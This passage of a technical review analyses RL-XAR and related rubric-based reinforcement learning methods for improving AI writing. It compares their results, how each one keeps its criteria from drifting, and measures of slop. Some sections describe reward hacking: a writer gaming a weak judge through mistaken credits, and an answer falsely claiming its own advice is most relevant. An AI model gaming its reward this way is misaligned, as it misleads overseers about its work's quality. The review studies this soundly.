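Once a learned rubric scores expert text above generated text, its scores can serve as the reward for training the writer. The writer then learns to avoid the faults that the rubric penalises, but it may pick up others that the rubric doesn't mention. RL-XAR therefore repeats the process in rounds. In each new round, the researchers learn a new rubric from the improved writer's text and use it to train the writer again.

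### The training step

For each training passage, the writer, Qwen3.5-27B, produces 16 drafts. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3.8-2.4T, scores them against a blind rubric for that passage, and GRPO updates the writer using these scores as rewards. Li and colleagues set the learning rate, which scales each update, to 3 × 10⁻⁶. They allowed up to 16,000 tokens per draft, so the writer can reason at length before writing a passage of a few hundred words.

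With five criteria per rubric, the judge gives 80 marks per prompt, so a single pass through the 2,244 paper examples requires about 36,000 drafts and 180,000 marks. The judge has 2.4 trillion parameters and the writer has 27 billion, although the judge's full name indicates that it uses only about 95 billion for each token.

Muse Spark judged the texts when the researchers learned the first rubrics, Qwen3.8 supplied the training rewards, and GPT-5.6 scored the finished writer. If the writer had only learned to exploit some quirk of Qwen3.8, its scores from GPT-5.6 should have shown little improvement. Using different judges doesn't help if the rubric itself is wrong, because they all apply the same criteria.

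### One rubric is not enough

For papers, the researchers learned three rubrics in turn. (Each "rubric" here is a meta-prompt that produces a separate rubric for every section.) They trained the writer after the first and again after the second, and used the third only for assessment. The table gives human-normalised scores, which are rescaled so that the expert text gets 10. A score above 10 means that the writer's sections scored higher than the experts'.

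| Writer | First rubric | Second rubric | Third rubric | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| After the first round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| After the second round | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

In the first round, the writer gained 2.9 points on the rubric it trained on and overtook the experts, but it lost 3.4 points on the second rubric and gained nothing on the third. Li and colleagues rank writers by their lowest score, and by that standard the first round made this writer worse.

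Some of the fall was to be expected, because the optimiser wrote the second rubric to put the newly trained writer as far below the experts as possible. A low score on it therefore proves little by itself. But the untrained writer scored 10.4 on the same rubric, so the criteria must describe faults that the untrained writer mostly lacked and that the first round introduced.

Li and colleagues don't say what those faults were, but vagueness is a good guess. The first rubric takes off many marks for detail that belongs in another section and few for leaving detail out, so a writer trained on it could learn to leave out too much. GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark, which tend to cover the whole paper in every section, got the two highest scores on the second rubric (11.5 and 11.4). That would make sense if the second rubric rewards detail.

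The third rubric is a fairer test of the first round, because the optimiser developed it against a later version of the writer. In the first round, the writer improved a lot on that round's rubric but not on the third, so what it learned was probably narrow.

After the second round, the writer returned to 10.4 on the second rubric, kept its gain on the first, and rose to 9.6 on the third, which it had never trained on. This last score is encouraging because the optimiser had searched for criteria on which this writer would do badly, yet the writer scored only 0.4 points below the experts on the criteria it found. However, the third rubric isn't an independent check, because it came from the same small set of papers as the others and may repeat some of their criteria.

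### Keeping the earlier rubrics

In the second round, the writer trained on both rubrics. The second rubric would have been a poor guide by itself, since eight of the ten AI writers in the comparison scored above the experts on it. The optimiser had learned it from a writer that no longer had the first set of faults, so there was no reason for the rubric to include them. A writer trained only on the newest rubric could develop those faults again without losing any reward.

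Suppose the writer has mostly mastered the first rubric and produces four drafts, with these invented scores:

| Draft | First rubric | Second rubric | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 4 |

In draft D, the writer has gone back to including results from other sections. D scores highest on the second rubric, so GRPO would reinforce it most if that rubric were the only one. With the average as the reward, D falls below the group mean of 6.5, and GRPO reinforces B instead. The first rubric doesn't affect the order of A, B and C, because all three score 9 on it. A rubric that the writer has learned to satisfy therefore has little influence until a draft violates it again.

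Li and colleagues don't say how they combined the scores during training, and the choice could matter. An average lets a gain on one rubric offset a loss on another. On the first two rubrics, the writer from the first round averages 9.0 and the untrained writer 9.25, so they look almost equally good even though the first-round writer had fallen to 7.0 on the second rubric. Using the lower score would prevent this, but each draft's reward would then depend on a single rubric and be more exposed to the judge's marking errors. Either way, each new rubric adds another full set of marks for every draft.

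### When to stop

The rounds are supposed to continue until rubric learning no longer finds a gap between the expert text and the writer's. None of the three experiments got that far. The paper run ended after two rounds of training, with the experts still 0.4 points ahead on the third rubric. The story and Wikipedia writers had one round each, and both finished well below the human authors.

If a run did reach that point, the writer might have caught up with the experts, the optimiser might have failed to identify the remaining difference, or the judge might have been unable to detect it. Both failures occurred in the rubric-learning experiments, where Muse Spark did poorly as the optimiser and Qwen3.5-27B failed as a judge of stories. A developer who followed the stopping rule with either set-up might have concluded that an untrained writer needed no training.

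The number of examples also limits how small a gap the rule can detect. Suppose the difference between expert and model scores has a standard deviation of 2 points across sections. Even if the 20 validation sections were independent, the average gap would have a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a true gap of 0.8 points could easily be indistinguishable from zero.

A developer can test the search by running it on a writer known to be worse, such as the untrained model. If the optimiser finds a gap for the worse writer but not for the trained one, the trained writer no longer has the faults that this optimiser and judge can detect, though readers still have to decide whether it has others.

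### Training the rubric and the writer together

Li and colleagues also tried an online variant, in which the rubric changes while the writer trains. They use GRPO to train the model that writes the rubrics, rather than an optimiser to rewrite a meta-prompt. Each rubric's reward depends on the gap it produces between the author's passage and the current writer's. The writer trains on these rubrics as they change, so a new fault can lower its reward before the fault becomes established.

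On stories, the online variant raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 2.8 to 6.0, compared with 8.2 for the main method. The comparison favours the main method, because the researchers scored both writers with the learned story rubric that the main method trained on. The online writer trained on other rubrics, so its gain is good evidence that the improvement carries over to criteria outside its training, though it is unknown whether readers would prefer its stories.

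The online run also shows how the stopping rule can mislead. According to the heading on the researchers' plot, the gap collapsed and the rubric generator could no longer separate the human text from the writer's. Yet the older, fixed rubric still scored the human text four points higher. The writer had caught up only on the criteria that the generator was producing by then. One possible cause is that the generator had narrowed its criteria and no longer picked up other differences. A store of earlier rubrics might have helped, just as a store of past answers helped RARO's critic keep detecting old tricks. Li and colleagues still expect a fully online approach to improve the method, but leave the question to future work.

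### Renewing criteria around a human-written rubric

Other researchers give a second reason to renew rubrics. A good writer eventually meets all the criteria, so its outputs all get the same reward and GRPO has no differences to learn from.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that starts with a human-written rubric for each prompt and adds to it during training. At every step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current writer and one from either the model before training or the writer from the previous step. It lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. It is also instructed to look for answers that exploit loopholes in the rubric. In one known trick, an answer says that its own advice is the most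 relevant, and the judge accepts the claim. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and tested it on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare Qwen's answers with another model's. Its win rate was 55.0%, compared with 46.4% after training on the human-written rubrics alone. Much of this gain seems to come from longer answers.

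| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

After the correction for length, training on the human-written rubrics brought no improvement, and the extra criteria added 2.4 points instead of 8.6. Some of the new criteria penalised padding, including one against "over-enumeration", but the writer evidently still got higher scores by writing more.

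Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train a rubric generator instead of asking an outside model for new criteria. The generator and the writer share one base model, and each has its own small set of additional weights. At every training step, the writer produces several answers and the generator several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer under every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics. A rubric's reward has four equally weighted parts:

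- how widely its scores for the answers vary
- how different its criteria are from one another
- how closely it resembles an existing rubric for the same question
- how much the answers improve, as measured by the existing rubric, when the writer revises them with the new one

The first part of the reward doesn't depend on which answer is better. A rubric that ranked the answers in reverse order would produce scores that vary just as much, so it would earn the same reward from this part. The last two parts keep the generator from producing such a rubric by tying it to the existing one, which in these experiments was the physicians' rubric from HealthBench.

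Qwen3-4B earned 36.6% of the available points on the hard part of HealthBench after training with EvoRubrics, compared with 27.8% after training on the physicians' fixed rubrics and 22.5% before training. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and testing, and the researchers ran each experiment once.

They also ran OnlineRubrics on the same data. The 4-billion-parameter model scored only 8.0%, far less than with the fixed rubrics. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well with OnlineRubrics (37.7%) as with fixed rubrics (38.3%). A single failed run may only reflect unsuitable settings, but the benefit of adding criteria doesn't seem to carry over reliably to new data.

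### Renewing criteria from the writer's own answers

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses no human-written rubrics. A single model, Qwen3-8B, both answers questions and writes rubrics for the answers. It trains for 50 steps as a writer, then for 50 steps as a rubric generator, and repeats the cycle. A small judge with 1.7 billion parameters stays fixed during training.

To train the generator, the method needs pairs in which one answer is better. It takes an answer from the current writer and one from 20 to 100 steps earlier, and assumes that the newer one is better. The reward for a rubric is then

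$$R = 0.7\,\big(J(a_{\text{new}}) - J(a_{\text{old}})\big) + 0.3\,F$$

where $J$ is the judge's score from 0 to 1 under that rubric, and $F$ is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 otherwise. Without the format term, the share of valid rubrics fell from over 85% to 23%. The researchers also describe two other ways of making pairs. Their text says that the default method uses all three, but their table of variants lists the comparison with older answers as the default. In that table, combining all three gives a slightly worse writer.

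EvoLM's trained writer averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for a writer trained on rubrics from GPT-4.1. Nearly all of that difference comes from one coding test, HumanEval+, where EvoLM's writer scored 86.2% and the other scored 58.7%. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended test of the twelve, EvoLM's writer did worse (42.2% against 45.5%).

Renewing the rubrics during training also seems to help only a little. When the researchers trained the rubric generator first and then froze it, the writer still averaged 68.3%. Changing the judge's size moved the average by up to 2.8 points with no clear pattern, so a one-point difference could easily be chance.

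EvoLM's rubrics became more specific. The share of criteria that were only short labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and more criteria contained an exact value. In one maths rubric, a criterion worth 80% of the weight gave the expected answer. This helps a small judge, which can check for an answer such as "144" more easily than it can assess a proof. The same pressure towards criteria that are easy to check could be harmful in prose, where the easiest things to check are keywords, formatting and length.

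Renewing rubrics on a fixed schedule doesn't keep them useful indefinitely. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained a model with EvoLM's alternating phases and checked it on 100 prompts. Up to step 800, all the answers to a given prompt received the same reward for 27% to 32% of the prompts. By step 1,000 this had risen to 44%, even though the rubrics had kept changing. The model's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

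Their own method, RACE, renews the rubrics when the rewards stop distinguishing between answers. It sorts each group of answers in one of three ways:

1. If the rewards differ enough, the writer trains on the group.
2. If the rewards are nearly equal and the answers are nearly the same, the method skips the group, because a better rubric would have little to distinguish.
3. If the rewards are nearly equal but the answers differ, the method blames the rubric and stores the group for later.

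When too many groups have high and nearly equal rewards for long enough, RACE switches to training the rubric generator. It takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from each stored group and rewards new rubrics for separating them in the same direction:

$$R = \text{clip}\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

Here $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ are the differences between the two scores under the old and new rubrics. Clipping keeps the reward between −1 and 1. Once the rubrics stop improving, the writer resumes training. Chen and colleagues at Peking University and Baidu report that RACE had the best average of the methods they compared and beat the strongest fixed-schedule method on all eight tasks. The tasks covered maths, code, reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how RACE would affect prose.

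### What keeps the criteria from drifting

When the rubric and the writer change together, both can drift away from what readers want while the rewards still look good. RL-XAR limits this drift by including the same expert passages in every comparison. The other methods use other reference points.

| Method | When the criteria change | How the method decides which answer is better | What holds the criteria in place |
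|---|---|---|---|
| RL-XAR | After each round | The expert's text counts as better | Expert passages and earlier rubrics |
| OnlineRubrics | At every step | A language model decides which differences matter | The human-written rubric, which the method never removes |
| EvoRubrics | At every step | It doesn't decide directly | Similarity to an existing rubric, and improvement measured by it |
| EvoLM | In alternating phases of 50 steps | The newer answer counts as better | A fixed judge and a penalty for moving far from the original model |
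| RACE | When rewards stop separating answers | The old rubric's ranking | A fixed judge and the old rubric's ranking |

EvoLM's assumption that newer answers are better is risky for prose. If the writer starts to pad its answers, the newer answers will be the padded ones, so the rubric generator is rewarded for criteria that favour padding. The writer then trains on those criteria and pads more. The fixed judge can prevent this only if it does not give padded text a higher score, even when the rubric favours padding.

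Some evidence suggests that EvoLM's rubrics hadn't drifted far by the end of training. When the small judge used them to pick the better of two answers, it agreed with expert-written medical rubrics 58.4% of the time, compared with 52.5% when it used rubrics from GPT-4.1. But guessing would give about 50%, so the agreement is weak.

RACE can sharpen an old rubric but can't correct it. If the old rubric scored the worse answer slightly higher, a new rubric that reversed the order would receive a negative reward. When the scores are exactly tied, a fixed rule decides which answer counts as better, which adds noise to training.

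A version of EvoRubrics without the existing rubric gives the most direct evidence of what an outside reference point contributes. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. RaR-Medicine is a second medical test, MT-Bench scores conversational answers from 1 to 10, and FollowBench measures how often an answer satisfies every instruction.

| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
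|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 56.0% | 7.82 | 47.8% |
| Physicians' fixed rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 6.04 | 32.5% |
| EvoRubrics without the existing rubric | 34.0% | 41.7% | 6.55 | 34.5% |
| Full EvoRubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.74 | 53.9% |

Without the existing rubric, the model improved on the test closest to its training data and got worse on the other three. These losses are consistent with Ding and colleagues' warning that a generator and writer built on the same model may reinforce each other's biases. But the model trained on the physicians' fixed rubrics lost about as much, so the missing rubric can't fully explain the losses. Only the version that both renewed its criteria and kept the physicians' rubrics as a guide avoided large losses. The online story run also combined a changing rubric with a fixed reference, the author's passage, in every comparison, but its rubric generator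 still stopped detecting a gap that an older rubric could detect.

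## Whether the writing improves

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B separately for each of the three tasks, then had GPT-5.6 judge its writing under the learned rubrics. Its score rose on all three tasks, but on Wikipedia it stayed far below the experts' score.

| Task | Untrained | Trained | Best other model | Share of the gap to the experts closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 79% |
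| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) | 75% |
| Wikipedia | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) | 18% |

### How to read the scores

These are human-normalised scores, so the expert text gets 10 by definition. Li and colleagues don't give the formula. The simplest one that fits their description is

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 10\times\frac{\text{writer's rubric score}}{\text{expert's rubric score}}$$

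On this reading, a writer that averages 4.8 when the experts average 5.0 gets a normalised score of 9.6. Those figures are realistic for papers, because Muse Spark gave the expert sections an average of 5.0 under the first learned rubric. A normalised score near 10 therefore means the writer did about as well as the experts, who may have earned only half marks.

Some of the improvement could come from better control of length, because training would have taught the writer to avoid the length penalty. The published results don't separate this effect from better writing.

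For the paper score, GPT-5.6 marked every writer under all three learned rubrics, and the lowest of the three results became the overall score. This means one excellent score can't make up for a weakness elsewhere, as it otherwise could have for the writer from the first round. But the overall score depends heavily on which rubrics are included, and adding a rubric can lower it but never raise it.

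For stories and Wikipedia there was only one rubric, and the writer had trained on it, so the 8.2 for stories is more comparable to the trained paper writer's 11.3 on the first rubric than to its overall 9.6.

### The results for papers

The full results are less favourable to the trained writer than its first place suggests.

| Writer | First rubric | Second rubric | Third rubric | Lowest score |
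|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained with RL-XAR | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.9 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
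| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 4B | 7.4 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The trained writer leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.2 points, but without the first rubric the two would tie for first place, each with a lowest score of 9.6. Six of the eight outside models, including Opus 5.5, got their lowest score on that rubric. Unlike them, the trained writer had practised on it for two rounds.

The third rubric gives a fairer comparison because no writer in the table trained on it. The trained writer and Opus 5.5 both score 9.6, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 both score 9.4. The tie is only a rough guide, because the optimiser aimed this rubric at the trained writer's faults but learned it from the same few papers as the other two rubrics. A difference of 0.2 in either direction means little.

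The results also have no error bars, so the trained writer's lead may be due to chance. Suppose GPT-5.6 marked 52 sections and the scores varied by about 1.5 points from one section to the next. The average would then have a standard error of about 0.2, which is as large as the lead.

On the second rubric, six of the eight outside models scored above the experts. Five of them also outscored the trained writer, although it had trained on this rubric and they had not.

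The optimiser fitted this rubric to the faults in one model's writing, and models such as GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark have different faults. A positive expert-model gap is therefore weak evidence about models that weren't used to learn the rubric. A developer who wants a general standard for expert writing would have to include texts from several models in the comparison pairs.

For the same reason, a score above 10 is poor evidence that a model writes better than the experts. On the same task, GPT-5.6 scored 8.5 on the first rubric and 11.5 on the second, so at least one of the rubrics must be missing something that matters.

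The best automatic evidence of improvement is the gain on the third rubric, from 8.4 to 9.6. This gain brought a fairly small model level with much stronger ones on criteria it hadn't trained on. Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 describe each writer's main failing, and it found "no clear weakness" in the trained model. But Opus 4.8 based these descriptions on the rubric scores, so they add no independent evidence.

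### The results for stories

The story writer has a larger lead, scoring 8.2 against 6.8 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5.5 scored 5.9, and the remaining models scored between 3.6 and 5.0. GPT-5.6 doesn't seem to have favoured its own stories as a judge, since it gave them 4.4.

The story writer was tested on 60 new passages, but they were scored on the same criteria it had been trained on. In the experiment on papers, the writer got worse in some ways during the first round of training, and only a newly learned rubric showed this. Li and colleagues don't report learning a second rubric by comparing the trained story writer's text with expert text, so they could have missed a similar decline.

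Neither the paper results nor the story results include a writer trained on an ordinary rubric or one fine-tuned directly on the expert passages, so it isn't clear how much of the gain required a learned rubric. Fine-tuning is a serious alternative for fiction, because it was enough to make MFA-trained readers prefer a model's excerpts in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

### Blind comparisons by readers

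Li and colleagues also did their own blind comparison of writing from the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3.5-27B. For papers, they used sections of their own publications, whose subject matter they know well. They preferred the trained model's version 16 times and the untrained model's twice. For stories, they preferred the trained model's version 19 times out of 20.

An exact sign test gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if the readers really had no preference. For papers, the calculation is

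$$p = 2\sum_{k=16}^{18}\binom{18}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{18} = \frac{2\times(153+18+1)}{262{,}144} \approx 0.0013$$

The factor of 2 allows for an equally lopsided result in the other direction.

| Task | Preferred trained | Preferred untrained | p-value | 95% interval for the true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 16 | 2 | 0.0013 | 65% to 99% |
| Stories | 19 | 1 | 0.00004 | 75% to almost 100% |

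Chance is therefore a poor explanation for either result, even with such small samples. But the intervals are wide, so the true win rate for papers could be as low as two in three.

The test also assumes that the comparisons are independent. They may not be, because several sections may have come from one paper, or one person may have judged many of them. The published account doesn't give the number of papers or judges. If the 18 sections came from five papers and the trained writer won overall on every paper, the same test applied to papers would give a p-value of 0.06.

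A bigger problem is that the researchers were the judges. They knew what their rubrics rewarded and could probably often guess which text was which. Their main complaint about the untrained model's paper sections was that they turned into "mini-papers" full of unnecessary results, which is what the first learned rubric penalises. Their preference may be sound, but it partly applies the rubric's standard instead of testing it. They had also written the original sections, so they may have favoured whichever version was closer to their own.

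The complaints about the untrained model's stories are more informative. The researchers found that it followed the author's style badly and resorted to poor similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". Most readers would recognise that as bad writing without a rubric.

Even with ideal judges, these comparisons could show only that training improved this model, because it was always compared with its untrained version. As in the human evaluation for *Writer-R1*, the readers saw no expert text, and they saw no frontier model's version either. The evidence that the model comes close to expert writing in the paper results therefore comes only from the rubric scores. Li and colleagues call both comparisons small and preliminary, and they accept that rubrics learned partly against their own model may be biased towards it.

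### Why the Wikipedia score stayed low

On Wikipedia, the trained writer scored 4.0, less than half of GPT-5.6's 8.9. GPT-5.6 graded its own sections there, which may have raised its score, but the trained writer also scored far below Claude Opus 5.5 (8.2) and Muse Spark (7.4).

Li and colleagues partly blame Qwen3.8, the judge that supplied the training rewards. Under the rubrics used for training, the gap between expert and model text was 1.10 points when Qwen3.8 scored them and 2.64 when GPT-5.6 did.

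The story results count against this explanation. On stories, Qwen3.8 found a gap of 2.22 points, 49% of the 4.52 points GPT-5.6 found. That share is only slightly higher than the 42% on Wikipedia, yet the story writer gained 5.4 points and the Wikipedia writer gained 1.3. The judge may still have mattered, because the absolute gap was twice as large for stories, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in gains.

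Another possible cause is that a model with 27 billion parameters doesn't know enough for a task that depends so much on memory. Reinforcement learning can teach it to choose and arrange what it knows, but a score out of ten doesn't supply facts it lacks, such as when a little-known bridge opened.

The scores of the untrained models fit this explanation quite well:

| Task | Where the facts come from | Untrained Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 | Difference |
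|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | The rest of the paper | 8.1 | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Stories | The writer can invent them | 2.8 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Wikipedia | Mostly the model's memory | 2.7 | 8.9 | 6.2 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested, showed a similar pattern. It scored close to GPT-5.6 on papers and stories but only 2.9 on Wikipedia.

This is still indirect evidence, because the researchers didn't measure factual accuracy, and the writer may have had the preceding text of the article to draw on. The Wikipedia writer also had about half as many training examples as the story writer, which may have contributed.

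Two experiments would help separate the causes. One would give the writer reference material on the subject and keep the same judge. The other would keep the task the same and use GPT-5.6 to supply the rewards. The writer's limited knowledge seems the more likely main cause, and if so, a better judge would help only a little.

### Whether slop fell

Li and colleagues present their method as a way of "unslopping AI", but they have no separate measure of slop. If a rubric search finds no gap between expert and model text, they treat this as being unable to identify slop in the model. Under that definition, a higher rubric score means less slop, regardless of what a reader would think of the text. Other researchers have tried to measure slop without using a training reward.

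**Faults marked by editors.** Shaib and colleagues had three professional copy-editors read news articles and short answers to search queries, highlight faulty passages, and label them for problems with density, relevance, factuality, bias, structure, coherence or tone. The editors agreed much more on where the faults were than on whether a text was slop. In the news articles, between 64% and 80% of one editor's highlights overlapped with another's. Agreement on the yes-or-no slop label was only poor to fair, even on a measure that allows for the label being fairly uncommon.

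Still, texts with more highlighted passages were more likely to get the slop label, with a correlation of 0.63, and irrelevance was the strongest single predictor. Counting marked faults is therefore more reliable than asking whether a text is slop.

The drawback is that people have to do the marking. GPT-5 labelled 8% of the texts slop, compared with 34% for the editors, and identified only 12% of the texts the editors had labelled slop. A classifier based on sentence structure did somewhat better than other automatic measures, but it scored only 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing.

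**Overused phrases.** Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, compare how often a word or phrase $p$ occurs in generated and human text:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

Researchers generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing with each of several models. In the output of Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common as in human text, partly because people hardly ever use the name. The construction "it's not X, it's Y" was only up to 6.3 times as common as in human writing, though readers notice it far more.

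A count of overused patterns is easy to produce and check, but it is a poor guide to quality. When Paech and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to avoid thousands of these patterns, they appeared 83% to 92% less often, but GPT-5's score for the quality of the writing changed by no more than 1%. Blocking the patterns during generation raised that score slightly.

For RL-XAR, a developer could list the phrases the writer overuses before training and compare them with those it overuses afterwards. The developer would have to make a new list for the trained writer, because the old one would miss any phrases the writer began to overuse during training.

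*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) counts words beyond the requested length, repeated openings, unusually even paragraphs and stock constructions. It tests 18 models on 112 everyday writing tasks, with up to ten attempts at each.

Roongta and colleagues' combined score ranked the models differently depending on the weights given to the four counts. None of three further checks, including a public vote, confirmed the middle of the ranking. Muse Spark 1.1 came seventeenth out of 18 in the paper but first on the project's website, which combines the counts differently and adds the public vote. The researchers therefore recommend looking at each count separately.

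Reinforcement learning might lead a writer to begin every story continuation in much the same way. The count of repeated openings could reveal this, but the RL-XAR tests can't, because a reader or judge who sees one continuation at a time would have no reason to object.

**Faults across a whole paper.** *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for faults that show only when sections are read together. It pairs 390 AI-generated papers with human papers on similar problems. Its six measures together identified the generated paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for Binoculars, a detector that works from word probabilities.

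One of these measures comes close to capturing the "mini-paper" fault by calculating the share of sentences in which at least half the text repeats eight-word sequences from an earlier section. Using it on generated conclusions would show whether RL-XAR had reduced copying from the rest of the paper, though it would miss paraphrased material.

The writing might score worse on another measure, which counts citations that the text doesn't group, compare or relate to other work. The first learned rubric bans mentioning the authors' own method in related work. This removes one good way to give a citation a purpose, though the writer can still compare earlier systems with each other.

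The RL-XAR paper reports none of these measures. The nearest evidence it offers is mostly informal:

| Way of measuring slop | Nearest evidence for RL-XAR |
|---|---|
| Faults marked by editors, from Shaib and colleagues | The researchers' own remarks on needless detail and weak focus |
| Overused phrases, from Paech and colleagues | Two examples of bad similes from the untrained model |
| Countable habits, from Roongta and colleagues | Average paragraph counts for stories, but no repeated attempts |
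| Breakdowns across a paper, from Oh and colleagues | The researchers' remarks on "mini-papers" |

The paper also compares the stories with those of the human authors on sentence length, punctuation and other surface statistics. These measure how closely the writer matches the authors' habits, but not how much slop it produces.

Papers and stories probably contain less slop after training, at least compared with the untrained model's. Needless detail and clichéd similes are the kind of fault editors mark, and the researchers strongly preferred the trained writer's texts. Nobody has measured how much the slop fell or whether new faults replaced the old ones. For Wikipedia, there is no evidence from readers.

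No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared yet, which is unsurprising for a preprint dated 30 October 2026. A replication would first have to learn new rubrics for most of the experiments, because Li and colleagues print the first learned meta-prompt for papers in full, but not the two later ones or those for stories and Wikipedia.

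## How a writer can score well without writing well

A writer's rubric reward can rise without the writing getting better, for two reasons. The judge may give credit for a criterion that the text doesn't meet, or the judge may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something that readers care about.

Suppose a rubric asks an introduction to name a gap in earlier work. A judge that gives full marks to "earlier methods have limitations" has made a mistake, which a better judge would avoid. But if an introduction names the gap exactly and also contains invented facts, and no criterion mentions accuracy, the fault is in the rubric and a better judge would give the same marks.

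*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, studies the two failures separately. It uses medical and scientific questions rather than literary prose, so it is a better guide to how these failures arise than to how often they would appear in imitations of a novelist.

### When the judge gives credit by mistake

Each question had its own rubric, and the judge marked every criterion as met or not met. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO four times. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a stronger, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers under the same rubrics. Only the judges differed, so any difference in score came from them.

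On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects. But a judge's accuracy on the untrained model's answers is a weak predictor of its accuracy on the trained model's answers, because training reinforces whatever answers the judge overrates.

To follow this, the researchers checked the writer every 25 training steps. They found the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check, and calculated what share of them the panel rejected:

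$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited the criterion, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members mark the answer as failing it.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

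By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that every panel member said the answer had failed.

The high starting values don't prove that the writer was already gaming the judge. A criterion that changes from "not met" to "met" is more likely than most to be a marking error, even if the writer has barely changed. Some of the rise could also have happened because real improvements were running out, so that errors made up a larger share of the new credits. But the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, so mistaken credits were building up.

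Larger writers had the same problem. For the writers with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical error rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

As a check, another grader, GPT-4.1, scored the writers on HealthBench. The writer trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost a quarter of its earlier gain, but their reported scores give about a fifth. The writer trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and kept almost all of its gain.

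The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 mistaken credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three kinds of error. The examples below are invented to show what each kind might look like in a paper's introduction.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The text meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the gap in earlier work and its consequences, and the text gives only the gap |
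| The judge infers something the text doesn't state | 34.6% | The text never states its contribution, but the judge works it out from the context |
| The judge accepts a related idea or a mention of the topic | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a particular flaw in earlier tests, and the text merely discusses testing |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. A stronger judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often.

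The panel can be wrong too. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had marked, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 for agreement with the experts. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, similar to the panel members, so some of the errors attributed to it may be the panel's. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger, because it agreed less with the experts (76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science) and its error rate rose during training.

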